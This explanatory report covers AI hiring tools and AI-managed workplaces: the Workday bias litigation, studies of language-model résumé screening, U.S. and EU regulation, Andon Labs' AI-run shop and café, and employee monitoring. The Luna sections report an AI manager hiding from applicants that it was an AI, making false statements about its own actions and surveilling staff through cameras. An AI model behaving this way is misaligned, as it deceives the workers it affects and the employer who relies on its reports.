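On 29 May, a magistrate judge refused the plaintiffs' request for the results of Workday's own bias tests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that attorney-client privilege covered the tests because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results. One reason for the rule is that companies might test less if opponents could obtain every result. But it also prevents the people with the strongest interest in an explanation from seeing the most direct evidence.

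On 22 June, Lin ruled on the amended claims. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe two points that matter beyond this case. California's employment discrimination law can apply to Workday even when an applicant lives in another state, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the screening tools from its California headquarters. Under a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, Workday would also be directly liable for its own part in the hiring process, whether or not the employer is liable. This could matter more to vendors than the 2024 federal ruling, because many of them are based in California.

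The other point concerned proxies, meaning information that stands in for a trait the software never sees. Jill Hughes, another plaintiff, brought a disability claim that HR Dive says concerns asthma and cancer survivorship. She alleges that software can infer poor health from a period of medical leave or from a work history that fits treatment and recovery. Deleting a "disability" field from the application form would not prevent this. Lin let the claim continue, which means only that Hughes may try to prove it. Lin struck out another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory about how Workday hires its own staff, both because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add them.

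In September the plaintiffs asked for class status (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). On 10 November Workday opposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination and, in a separate filing, asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the arguments.

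Workday says it is a vendor that "made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It argues that whether it acted as an employer's agent must be decided job by job, because more than 11,500 organisations use its software, each configures it differently, and the three disputed features came from two companies that trained them on different data. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the age collective. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

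The missing age analysis is probably the most serious of these problems. In 2025 Lin expected that graduation years and work histories could stand in for age, but someone still has to do the calculation to support an age discrimination claim. The argument about missing scores is weaker than it sounds. Workday told the court in 2025 that it could see which customers had switched on AI features and, with a customer's consent, could look up an applicant's skills score. Applicants have no way to get this information themselves.

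Workday also compares the plaintiffs' accounts of the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature with their accounts of the nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs describe the same outcomes in both groups, rejection or silence. One might expect a difference if the software were harming applicants, but a modest effect on pass rates would not show up in these accounts. Most applications for most jobs fail, and the plaintiffs joined the case because employers kept rejecting them.

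Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, applicants could still pursue their age claims, but each would have to do so alone (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). Few could afford to, and a single applicant would have little evidence of a disparity in pass rates, which shows up only across many applicants. Workday maintains that the allegations are false (ITPro, *‘The claims in the suit are false’*).

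### Bias tests on language models

The plaintiffs cannot see Workday's internal tests, so published experiments are the next best evidence on whether screening software is likely to discriminate. These experiments test general language models, not Workday's products. Researchers usually give a model the same application under different names and check whether its assessment changes.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang, Lin and colleagues had five models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for entry-level jobs, with names that randomly signalled race and sex. Among candidates with similar experience and education, the models gave women higher scores than men and gave Black men lower ones. At a given cutoff, these differences could change a candidate's chance of selection by roughly one to three percentage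 points.

A difference that small would usually fall within the four-fifths guideline. If one group's pass rate is 30% and another's is 27%, the ratio is 0.90, above the 0.80 threshold. Over a million applications from the second group, though, the gap amounts to 30,000 more rejections.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that telling language models not to discriminate removed bias from their hiring decisions in simple tests. When they added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12%. The models consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. They could infer race from clues such as an applicant's college, and their written reasoning gave no sign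 of it. The researchers then directly altered the models' internal representations of race and sex, which cut the differences to below 2.5% in every test.

The two studies disagree about Black men, and the wording of the task may explain part of the difference. A bias that changes with the wording is more troubling for an employer than a consistent one, because a vendor's test of the model under one set of instructions may not hold once the employer adds its own. The models in both studies are now old, and neither study measured age discrimination, the central issue in *Mobley*. Both studies also tested models acting alone, without a recruiter who might correct or follow the ranking.

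### Disparate impact without federal enforcement

The federal government supported Mobley in 2024 but has since abandoned the kind of claim he is bringing. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that a 2025 executive order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop disparate-impact theory from their civil rights work. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's reading of disparate impact in the main civil rights statute, including the guidelines that contain the four-fifths test, is unconstitutional.

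The Justice Department argues that the guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination, because employers could be liable for unequal outcomes regardless of intent and might consider race in hiring to avoid that liability. This concern has some basis, since an employer that adjusts a screening tool until the pass rates match has, in a sense, taken race into account. But an employer can also respond to a disparity by checking whether the tool measures anything the job requires and dropping it if it doesn't, which treats no applicant differently because of race.

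The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change to the statute. The Employer Handbook, a blog on employment law, adds that employees can still sue and that the EEOC had already stopped bringing these cases. Congress wrote disparate impact into the civil rights statute in 1991, and only Congress or the courts can remove it. The opinion concerns that statute, which covers race and sex, so it does not directly affect Mobley's age claim.

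The EEOC plans to rescind the guidelines, according to National Law Review, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Applicants could still sue, but employers would lose the agency's 0.80 benchmark and have less guidance on what counts as a suspicious disparity. Bloomberg Government reports that the opinion already complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing their hiring tools. An employer that stops testing avoids creating a record of any unfavorable results, but it also loses the chance to find a fault before it affects several thousand applicants.

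For now, then, enforcement of federal law against biased hiring software depends on private plaintiffs, who have to find the evidence themselves.

### The right to see the file

Two job seekers, Kistler and Bhaumik, filed *Kistler v. Eightfold* in a California state court in January 2026. They sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, so they avoid the problem of proving discrimination. Eightfold AI sells a hiring platform whose customers include Microsoft and PayPal. Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that Eightfold assembles a profile of each applicant, partly from outside sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and scores the applicant from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success". It also alleges that employers typically look only at the highly ranked candidates. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data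 Use* (2026) mentions labels such as "team player" and "introvert", and lists the case under a federal court number.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, best known for credit scores, also covers reports on a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics that a company sells for use in hiring. Congress was worried about private dossiers. Kistler and Bhaumik quote a Senate sponsor's account of a company whose files on 45 million people recorded drinking and adultery and drew largely on conversations with neighbours.

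If the Act applies, an applicant gains rights that discrimination law does not give her. Suppose Eightfold's profile wrongly shows that a software engineer has been out of work since 2023, which lowers her score from 4 to 2. Before rejecting her because of the report, the employer would have to give her a copy and a summary of her rights. She could dispute the error, and Eightfold would normally have 30 days to investigate. She wouldn't have to show that the error was related to her age or race, or that other people had suffered similar errors.

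Fortune (2026) reports that Eightfold disputes the claims. The result probably depends on whether Eightfold counts as a "consumer reporting agency", a business that assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. Eightfold looks much like a background-check company if it gathers data from elsewhere and sells an assessment, but more like the employer's own software if it only processes what the applicant sent to that employer. The plaintiffs rely on 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, under which a company that trains an algorithm on consumer data to score workers could qualify. But the bureau withdrew that guidance in 2025, so the court will have to interpret the statute without it.

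A right of correction works for a wrong date or a stranger's criminal record, but it's hard to see how anyone would correct a 2 out of 5 for "likelihood of success", because the score is a prediction and may rest on accurate facts. The applicant would at least learn that the score existed. Mobley didn't know of any such score when he sued.

### State and city rules

Several states and one city have written rules for hiring software specifically. None of them depends on the federal government's view of disparate impact.

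| Rule | In force | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut, SB 5 | 1 October 2026 | Stops employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim | The applicant must still prove discrimination |
| California, employment regulations | 1 October 2025 | Apply discrimination law to automated decision systems and require employers to keep the data for four years | They do not oblige an employer to test for bias |
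| Illinois, HB 3773 | 1 January 2026 | Forbids AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, and requires notice that the employer uses AI | It does not require an audit |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Requires a yearly independent bias audit, a published summary and notice to candidates | The audit covers race, ethnicity and sex, but not age or disability |

Mills calls Connecticut's provision the strictest on employer liability in any American state, but it may change less than that suggests. Employers that chose staff with a biased test never had much of a defence in saying that somebody else wrote it. The provision is most useful against the sort of argument Air Canada seemed to make about its chatbot, and California's AB 316 is similar in that respect.

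California's regulations come closest to the agency ruling in *Mobley*. They define an employer's agent to include anyone who carries out a function the employer traditionally performs, such as screening applicants, even through an automated system. Testing for bias isn't compulsory, but a court may consider whether a company tested, how recently and thoroughly it did so, and what it did about the results, so a company with no evidence of testing is in a weaker position. After the privilege ruling of May 2026, a vendor may have to choose between using its tests to defend itself and keeping them from the other side.

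The Illinois statute is closest to traditional disparate-impact law, because liability depends on effects and the text doesn't mention intent. It also forbids employers to use zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group, which matters because neighbourhood and race overlap so much in Chicago.

New York City's law is the oldest of the four and the only one with an enforcement record. An auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the most successful group, as in the example of the 300 and the 210. The employer must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum. A company could publish a ratio of 0.70 and still comply, though doing so might give a rejected applicant evidence for a discrimination claim. The law also applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers initially decide whether theirs do.

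Mills notes that penalties run up to $1,500 per violation for each day, which could add up quickly if imposed. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. The responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. When auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three quarters of them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

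The shortage of complaints is not surprising, and it is probably poor evidence of how well employers behave. An applicant whose employer failed to tell her about its software can complain about that failure only if she learns of the software some other way.

### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act puts more of the work on companies before anyone applies for a job. It classes AI systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, whether they are ranking tools or AI agents. The provider, usually the vendor, must manage the system's risks, examine its training data for bias, document how it works, and design it so that it records events automatically and a person can oversee it. The employer must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system. Applicants significantly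 affected by a decision can ask the employer to explain the system's role in it.

Much of this would have helped Mobley. He would have known that software had assessed him, and he could have asked what part its assessment played in each rejection. The logs would have recorded which applications the software scored, a question Workday and the plaintiffs are still disputing three and a half years after he sued.

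Employers and vendors were due to meet these duties from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for hiring systems to 2 December 2027. Until then, applicants in the EU have to rely mainly on existing discrimination and data protection law. The disclosure duty in Article 50 already covers recruitment chatbots, but not programs that rank applications in the background.

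## What happens when an AI agent manages employees?

Unlike software that only ranks applicants, an AI agent can also manage the people it hires, setting their hours and judging how well they follow its rules. The best-documented case is Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood. Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI systems behave in real businesses, opened it in April 2026 with an agent called Luna as the manager. Luna recommended dismissing an employee, but only after people at Andon Labs had prompted it twice, and they reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The company's announcement in August said that Luna had fired the employee.

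### A shop with an AI manager

According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Andon Labs leased premises for three years and told the AI agent Luna to run a profitable shop there. It gave Luna a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It runs the shop through email, a phone line, the card and security cameras. Customers pick up a wired telephone and tell Luna what they want to buy. By August the shop had made sales but no profit.

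Luna has kept its name, but the model behind it has probably changed. The Next Web says Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, while The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.8. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026), published in December, shows Claude Fable 5.2 on the shop's screen. A new model may apply the same handbook more strictly or more leniently, so the staff could in effect get a new manager without being told.

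Reports also differ on the number of staff. Fortune (2026) counts two full-time workers, while Pirate Wires (2026) says Luna had hired three people before the dismissal, including a part-timer who had been there from the start. A parody of the story, set in a Hayes Valley grocery, is also circulating.

### Interviews with an AI that did not say so

Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed and interviewed applicants by phone. The Next Web reports that Luna offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they lacked retail experience.

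Luna sometimes did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said that being run by AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because this might confuse candidates and put good ones off before they had read about the role. A model's explanation of its conduct is not very good evidence of why it acted that way, but this reason deserves an answer because a human recruiter could easily give it too.

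This is a poor reason, because if the fact would put applicants off, it matters to their decision, and someone who accepts the job may turn down another. Applicants also can't easily ask about something that hasn't occurred to them. An advert can't mention everything, but Luna could have raised the subject during the call, before making an offer. Moneywise reported that Felix Johnson, whom Luna hired, had been wary because of AI scams. If the shop had been in Illinois, state law would have required it to tell applicants that it was using AI.

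### Rotas, false statements and cameras

The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. It also approved a seven-day working week for one employee, according to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site summarising an article in The Decoder. California generally entitles employees to one day's rest in seven and requires extra pay for a seventh consecutive day. Andon Labs, as the employer, would owe that pay.

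Some failures left the staff unable to do their jobs. In June two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy two mugs while Luna was offline. Nobody had authorised the employee on duty to take cash or a card. The purchase took about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken. A customer in that position will probably complain to the employee, who in this case had less power over the sale than the software did.

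Luna also made false statements. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, says that it lied about its actions in running the shop. AI generated the entry's summary, and "lied" may be too strong, since a language model can claim to have done something simply because the claim fits the conversation, without checking any record. Whether it lied matters little to a worker whose AI manager says it has approved her leave when it hasn't. She needs a record of what the agent did because she can't rely on its own account.

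Luna's use of the cameras was more deliberate. According to SUCCESS, Luna reviewed security footage, saw an employee checking a phone during a slow hour and updated the employee handbook. Many human managers have made petty rules about phones, but they rarely have time to watch hours of footage, as software can. Privacy and data protection law determines whether an employer has legal grounds for such monitoring.

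SUCCESS also says that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour lower than that of a man it hired. Other accounts of the shop do not mention this. With two or three employees, the gap might reflect differences in experience or duties. If it did not, Andon Labs would have had an equal-pay problem even though nobody there had decided to pay women less.

### Seventeen late arrivals

Luna wrote a handbook six days before it hired anyone. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. Andon Labs said the handbook then "disappeared" from Luna's memory. A language model does not remember earlier work by itself. The program around it has to save documents and put the relevant ones back into the model's input, so a policy the program never retrieves has no effect on what the model does.

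One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts and on time for six, so the third late arrival came by the ninth shift at the latest. On one shift, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. TechFeed reports that Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass. The employee also bought personal snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

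It is unclear how much warning the employee had. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, says Luna issued repeated warnings, and The Next Web adds that it arranged extra training. Yet TechFeed describes an earlier Andon Labs post saying that Luna and its counterpart at a café in Stockholm had given no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. The posts may cover different periods. The discrepancy would matter in a dispute, because an employee who is never warned about lateness can reasonably conclude that the employer accepts it.

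Eventually people at Andon Labs stepped in and told Luna to run "a deep memory search" for its guidelines, then consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the policy and recommended only a warning. TechFeed describes this warning as verbal, while Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* describes it as formal. Someone at Andon Labs then pointed out that the employee had already received formal warnings. Luna went back through the record and recommended dismissal, suggesting a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan as an alternative.

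People at the company reviewed the recommendation and decided to dismiss the employee. Pirate Wires reports that Luna thought it best to deliver the news in a conversation, so a human did.

It was fair to supply the missing fact about earlier warnings, since any manager should have it before deciding. The question about fit is more of a problem, because a manager who hears it from the owners will probably guess what answer they expect, and language models are also sensitive to such hints. Andon Labs could have asked Luna to review everyone's attendance instead. Because it didn't, we can't tell how far Luna was applying its policy and how far it was following the company's lead.

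Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human boss would probably have fired the employee much sooner. That seems right, and given this record, dismissal was not obviously harsh. Luna's process was worse than the outcome, because the employee worked for weeks under a manager that had lost its own rules and got them back only after the owners had begun to wonder whether the employee should stay.

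### The same decision with seven models

Andon Labs then replayed the case with seven AI models, three times each. TechFeed reports that four of the models recommended dismissal all three times, and that more capable models tended to do so more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra never recommended it. Andon Labs later tested the older GPT-4o, which chose dismissal in 20% of runs.

Three runs per model is very few. A model that recommends dismissal 70% of the time would do so in all three runs in about a third of such tests, and one that recommends it half the time would not recommend it at all in one test out of eight. The pattern across models is therefore suggestive, but the results are weak evidence for ranking any one model above another.

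The test also used only one case, in which dismissal was a reasonable answer, so a greater readiness to dismiss might reflect either harshness or a better reading of the record. A second case would help to separate the two. For example, the employee could be late just as often because of a disability she had reported by email months earlier, and a careful manager would find the email and hesitate to dismiss her. Petersson worries about how models are changing. An Inc. report republished by The Star quotes him as saying that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals".

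The hiring results are more worrying because every model made the same mistake. Luna was looking for a replacement, and an applicant's file contained several warning signs. In all 21 replays, the models recommended hiring the applicant and treated frequent job changes as a sign of broad experience.

When Andon Labs reminded the models what had gone wrong with the previous employee, they switched to checking references first in 18 of the 21 replays. Luna could not reach any of the referees but gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring, as the models did in 17 of the 21 replays. Andon Labs finally required at least one confirmed reference, and the applicant did not get the job.

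Some of this leniency may be harmless or even welcome, since employers often reject frequent job changers without good reason. But the models identified a reference check as necessary and then mostly went ahead without one. An employer that wants a check to happen should therefore block the offer until somebody has recorded the result.

### What Luna decided and what the company kept

"AI boss fires human" describes Luna's role in the dismissal poorly, but Luna did have real control over other parts of the work.

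| Matter | What Luna did | What Andon Labs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Premises and spending | Chose the stock, prices and opening hours | Signed the lease and approved significant purchases |
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed and made offers | Formally employed everyone, and later insisted on a reference |
| Working time | Wrote and changed the rota | The legal duty to provide rest days and overtime pay |
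| Pay | Negotiated rates with staff | A guarantee of pay and full legal protection |
| Dismissal | Recommended it after two prompts | Started the process, reviewed the recommendation and carried it out |

In the post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna, an AI agent, lists decisions it made in one week without prior human approval. They include orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and changes to employees' schedules. A schedule change can cost a worker a day's pay or leave her without childcare, so an employer shouldn't treat it as a minor decision like buying greeting cards. People at the company looked most closely at dismissal, although the rota affected staff every week.

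According to the same post, Luna owns the outcomes, and if the shop fails, the failure will be Luna's. This isn't true in any sense that helps an employee, because Luna has no wages to lose and no money of its own to compensate anyone. The $100,000 came from Andon Labs, and an employee with unpaid overtime would have to claim the pay from the company.

Fortune reports that in the post that launched the shop, the company said no one's livelihood depended on an AI's judgement alone, and added "For now". But its long-term goal is autonomous organisations without humans in the loop, according to *Andon Labs*, a profile on the website of its backer, Y Combinator. The profile also states that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage."

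The staff of Andon Market are safer because people review dismissals, a step the company hopes to do without. There is an argument for removing human review, because reviewers who click "approve" all day may not be checking anything. But dismissals are rare, and the people who reviewed this one had time to read the file and knew something Luna had missed.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs runs a similar experiment at a café in Stockholm, where the agent is called Mona. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers, all by itself.

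Willison (2026) quotes the company's account of Mona's purchasing. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its odder orders on a shelf in view of customers, which they called the "Hall of Shame".

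The staff could ridicule Mona openly, which suggests they did not much fear it. But Mona's suggestion about the oven was an unsafe instruction from a manager, and nobody was hurt because the baristas knew better and felt able to object. A new employee on a trial shift might have followed it.

The café has passed a Swedish labour inspection, according to Fortune. This is some evidence that an agent can run a workplace without obviously breaking the rules. Swedish inspectors mainly examine the working environment, including physical hazards, workload and how the employer organises the work, and check whether the employer finds and deals with risks. They do not certify that a manager's hiring or disciplinary decisions are fair, and passing does not settle whether software may make those decisions.

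Employees are better protected against dismissal in Sweden than in California, whether their manager is a person or an AI agent. In Sweden, an employer needs objective grounds to dismiss a permanent employee. If the reasons are personal, it must normally warn the employee two weeks beforehand and tell their union, if they have one. In California, as in most of the United States, an employer can usually dismiss a worker for any reason that is not illegal. Luna's handbook might have given the San Francisco employee a little more protection, because California courts sometimes treat an employer's written disciplinary policy as an implied promise. If so, Andon Labs would have been bound by the handbook's rules, even though its software wrote them and later lost them.

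### A manager nobody can discipline

Employees can hold a human manager to account informally. They can argue with her, embarrass her in front of colleagues or complain to her boss, and she has a reputation and a job to protect. None of this works on Luna, the AI manager. Luna will give a fluent explanation if an employee asks for one, but a complaint has no consequences for Luna unless a person takes it up.

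At Andon Market this may not have mattered much. A worker told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". He found his former colleague unreliable and strange, and he worried more about the shop's failure to make money. But in Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers*, other workers called the experience "nauseating and disgusting". Too few people have worked there for either opinion to show how employees in general would react.

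People have made an automated decision-maker accountable before. CU Boulder (2026) describes research on ClueBot, a program that evaluated Wikipedia edits and sometimes overruled contributors. At the time, it caught about 70% of the edits that people had identified as vandalism. Contributors objected publicly during the approval process, and the developers refined ClueBot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions.

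A shop could easily copy the last of these by giving staff the name of a person who can overturn the agent's decisions. The bargaining is harder to copy, because Wikipedia's editors were debating whether the bot should run at all, and nobody could withhold their wages for objecting. An employee usually meets an AI manager after the employer has decided to use it, so she can't have much influence over it without a union or a legal right.

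Andon Market is also an unusual employer, and its managers wanted attention. The company's post about the dismissal appeared on 14 August, the same day as an exclusive by Perrigo (2026), *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*. The shop's website advertises its coverage in the New York Times and on NBC News. Barmann (2026) says in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the shop has no clear purpose beyond marketing the startup behind it.

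Publicity does not make the facts false, and Andon Labs published details that embarrass its product, which an ordinary employer would probably not have done. But the company knew that journalists would write about how it treated its staff, so it had a strong reason to guarantee their pay and review a dismissal with care. It also says it never expected the shop to make a profit. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent can lose a policy or a rota, but very weak evidence of how often this happens or of what an employer with 2,000 staff and a thin margin would do with the same software.

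Most employers will probably start less visibly, with human managers who ask a chatbot whether to fire someone. Fortune (2025) reported on such managers, often at companies that have given them little training or guidance. In July 2026, 26 employees accused Meta of using AI to target workers on medical, parental or family leave in a round of 8,000 layoffs, according to Fortune. These are allegations, and nothing suggests that an agent ran the process. Still, other employees are likely to face the same problem of finding out what the software did when their company does not want to publish its logs.

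### The drivers Uber dismissed

Andon Labs says that, to its knowledge, no AI boss had fired a human employee before. That may be true of employees managed by an AI agent, but companies had been using software to end people's work for years. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers for Uber and Ola, ride-hailing companies whose European operations were based in the Netherlands. The companies' systems scored drivers, matched them with passengers and looked for patterns that suggested fraud, but they were not AI agents.

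In one case, Uber closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software flagged signs of fraud. The drivers denied fraud and said Uber had never properly explained what they were supposed to have done. Uber answered that members of a specialist team had examined the cases. A lower court accepted this, but the appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown what those employees knew or how they had weighed the evidence. The appeal court described their part as not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The decisions therefore came under the GDPR's restrictions on decisions made solely by automated means, and Uber had to explain them.

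The other rulings concerned how the companies managed drivers who were still working. Ola gave drivers a fraud probability score and an earnings profile, and used both to allocate trips. The court held that drivers were entitled to know the main factors behind such decisions and how those factors counted. The companies objected that disclosure would expose trade secrets and help dishonest drivers avoid detection, but the court would not let them use secrecy to refuse any meaningful explanation. Their objection does justify withholding the precise threshold for a fraud alert, because a driver who knows exactly which pattern triggers an alert can avoid it. A driver can answer an accusation of fraud without knowing that threshold.

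The drivers won the case but did not quickly get their explanations. Later in 2023, a Dutch court found that Uber had still not fully complied with the order and held it liable for €584,000 in penalties.

Andon Labs' review would very likely have passed the test that Uber failed. The company's staff started the inquiry, corrected the record and considered an alternative, which is far more than a symbolic act. The Amsterdam court's reasoning would cause the company more difficulty in hiring. If Mona rejects a barista's application in Stockholm and no person reads it, software has made the whole decision, and the applicant may never find out.

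### Europe's rule that a person must decide

The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further than the Amsterdam rulings. It covers digital labour platforms, which are companies such as Uber that use automated systems to organise work customers request through an app or website. Its main rules on automated management protect self-employed workers as well as employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

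Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review and should get a substantiated reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or compensate her. The people who oversee the system need the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

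That last protection matters because an employee who overrules the software and turns out to be wrong has made a visible mistake, while one who approves a bad recommendation can blame the software. Without the protection, a sensible employee will usually approve whatever the software recommends.

Platforms object that human decisions are slow. If three passengers report at two in the morning that a driver is drunk, the driver's account shouldn't stay active until the office opens. This is a good reason to have someone on duty at night, which a platform that operates all night can afford. The objection is stronger for small restrictions, such as a short block after a failed identity check, where human review would add delay and probably little thought.

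The directive would not have helped the staff of either Andon business, because a shop and a café are not labour platforms. Under EU law, a courier whose app closes her account has a right to a human decision and written reasons, while a barista whose AI manager tries to dismiss her must rely on national employment law and the GDPR. This difference is hard to justify. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workplaces.

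### California's "No Robo Bosses" bills

California nearly enacted a general rule in 2025. State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", would initially have required human oversight of promotion, demotion, discipline and dismissal, according to Fortune (2025). The legislature passed a narrower version that would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relied primarily on such a system would have needed a human reviewer to look at other evidence too, such as the personnel file or a supervisor's assessment.

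Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 13 October 2025. He agreed that workers needed protection from misuse of the technology, but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that would have applied even to innocuous tools. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had argued that the bill was too broad and costly and overlapped with rules state agencies were already writing.

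The complaint about notices was partly fair. Workers who get notices about every scheduling or payroll program will soon stop reading them, and a small shop would have to work out which of its programs required a notice. The point about overlap is weaker. California's employment regulations apply discrimination law to automated systems, but an employee fired because an agent confused her timesheet with a colleague's has not necessarily been discriminated against.

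Employers can also argue that human review preserves the faults of human managers, who have favourites and forget past decisions. This is probably the best case for automated discipline, because software could apply one rule to everybody and keep a record. A well-built attendance system might do this, but Luna did not, since it recorded six late arrivals out of 17 and a person had to tell it about the earlier warnings. *From Hire to Fire*, an article in the University of Miami's business law review, argues that when a robot fires an employee, the law must focus on the need for human involvement.

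In 2026 McNerney introduced a successor bill, SB 947, which again centred on human review of discipline and dismissal. If SB 7 had been law when Andon Market opened, the August dismissal would probably have met its human-review rule, because people at the company had consulted the record and added to it. Luna's recruitment of staff would have been harder to defend, since the bill also required employers to tell applicants when they used an automated system in hiring decisions.

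## Can employees consent to being watched by and for AI agents?

Employees can consent to some monitoring, but an employer can rarely rely on that consent alone. An employee who depends on her job usually can't refuse freely. An AI agent that reads her messages also reads what colleagues and customers wrote to her, and they haven't consented. European regulators therefore expect employers to justify monitoring on other grounds. American law mostly requires employers to tell staff about it, although some states let people sue if someone records them without permission.

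### Four kinds of monitoring

Suspicious managers have long watched their staff, as Luna did when it used the shop's cameras to catch an employee with a phone. Agents also collect information about staff for reasons unrelated to discipline.

Companies that build agents need examples of people using computers. In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' work computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take some screenshots. Fortune's *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) says the software ran on a set list of apps and websites. Meta's models were poor at tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and according to a memo to staff, employees could help just by doing their daily work.

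According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Meta promised not to use the recordings in performance reviews. When an employee asked about opting out, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Gmail was on the approved list, so he suggested that anyone worried avoid checking personal email at work. The same week, Meta confirmed layoffs, and some employees later sued over them.

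In early June, Meta let staff pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time and let some request exemptions, as Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026) reports. Later that month it halted the programme because anyone in the company could see the data. TechNadu's *Meta Pauses Model Capability Initiative (MCI) Over Data Security Concerns* says the data included private conversations and transcriptions, and that earlier reports had accused Meta of collecting more than it had described. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported in September that the programme was still suspended, that it would be optional if it came back, and that Meta had not said whether it had trained any model on the data.

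The second kind of monitoring is a by-product of the agent's work. An agent has to read email to answer it and see the calendar to arrange a meeting. Early in 2026 Microsoft confirmed that a fault in its Copilot assistant had caused it to summarise emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders even when the sender had labelled them confidential. The assistant was processing information about the people discussed in those emails, although nobody had intended to monitor them.

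Agents can also score or direct staff. KESQ's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) describes Patty, a chatbot in the headsets of Burger King employees, which tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you and alerts staff when a soda fountain is running low. According to Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, employees suing Meta say AI tools scored their productivity during their leave and the scores determined who lost their jobs. The judge declined to block the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case. Meta says its workforce decisions are "made by people" (Tilo, *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*, 2026).

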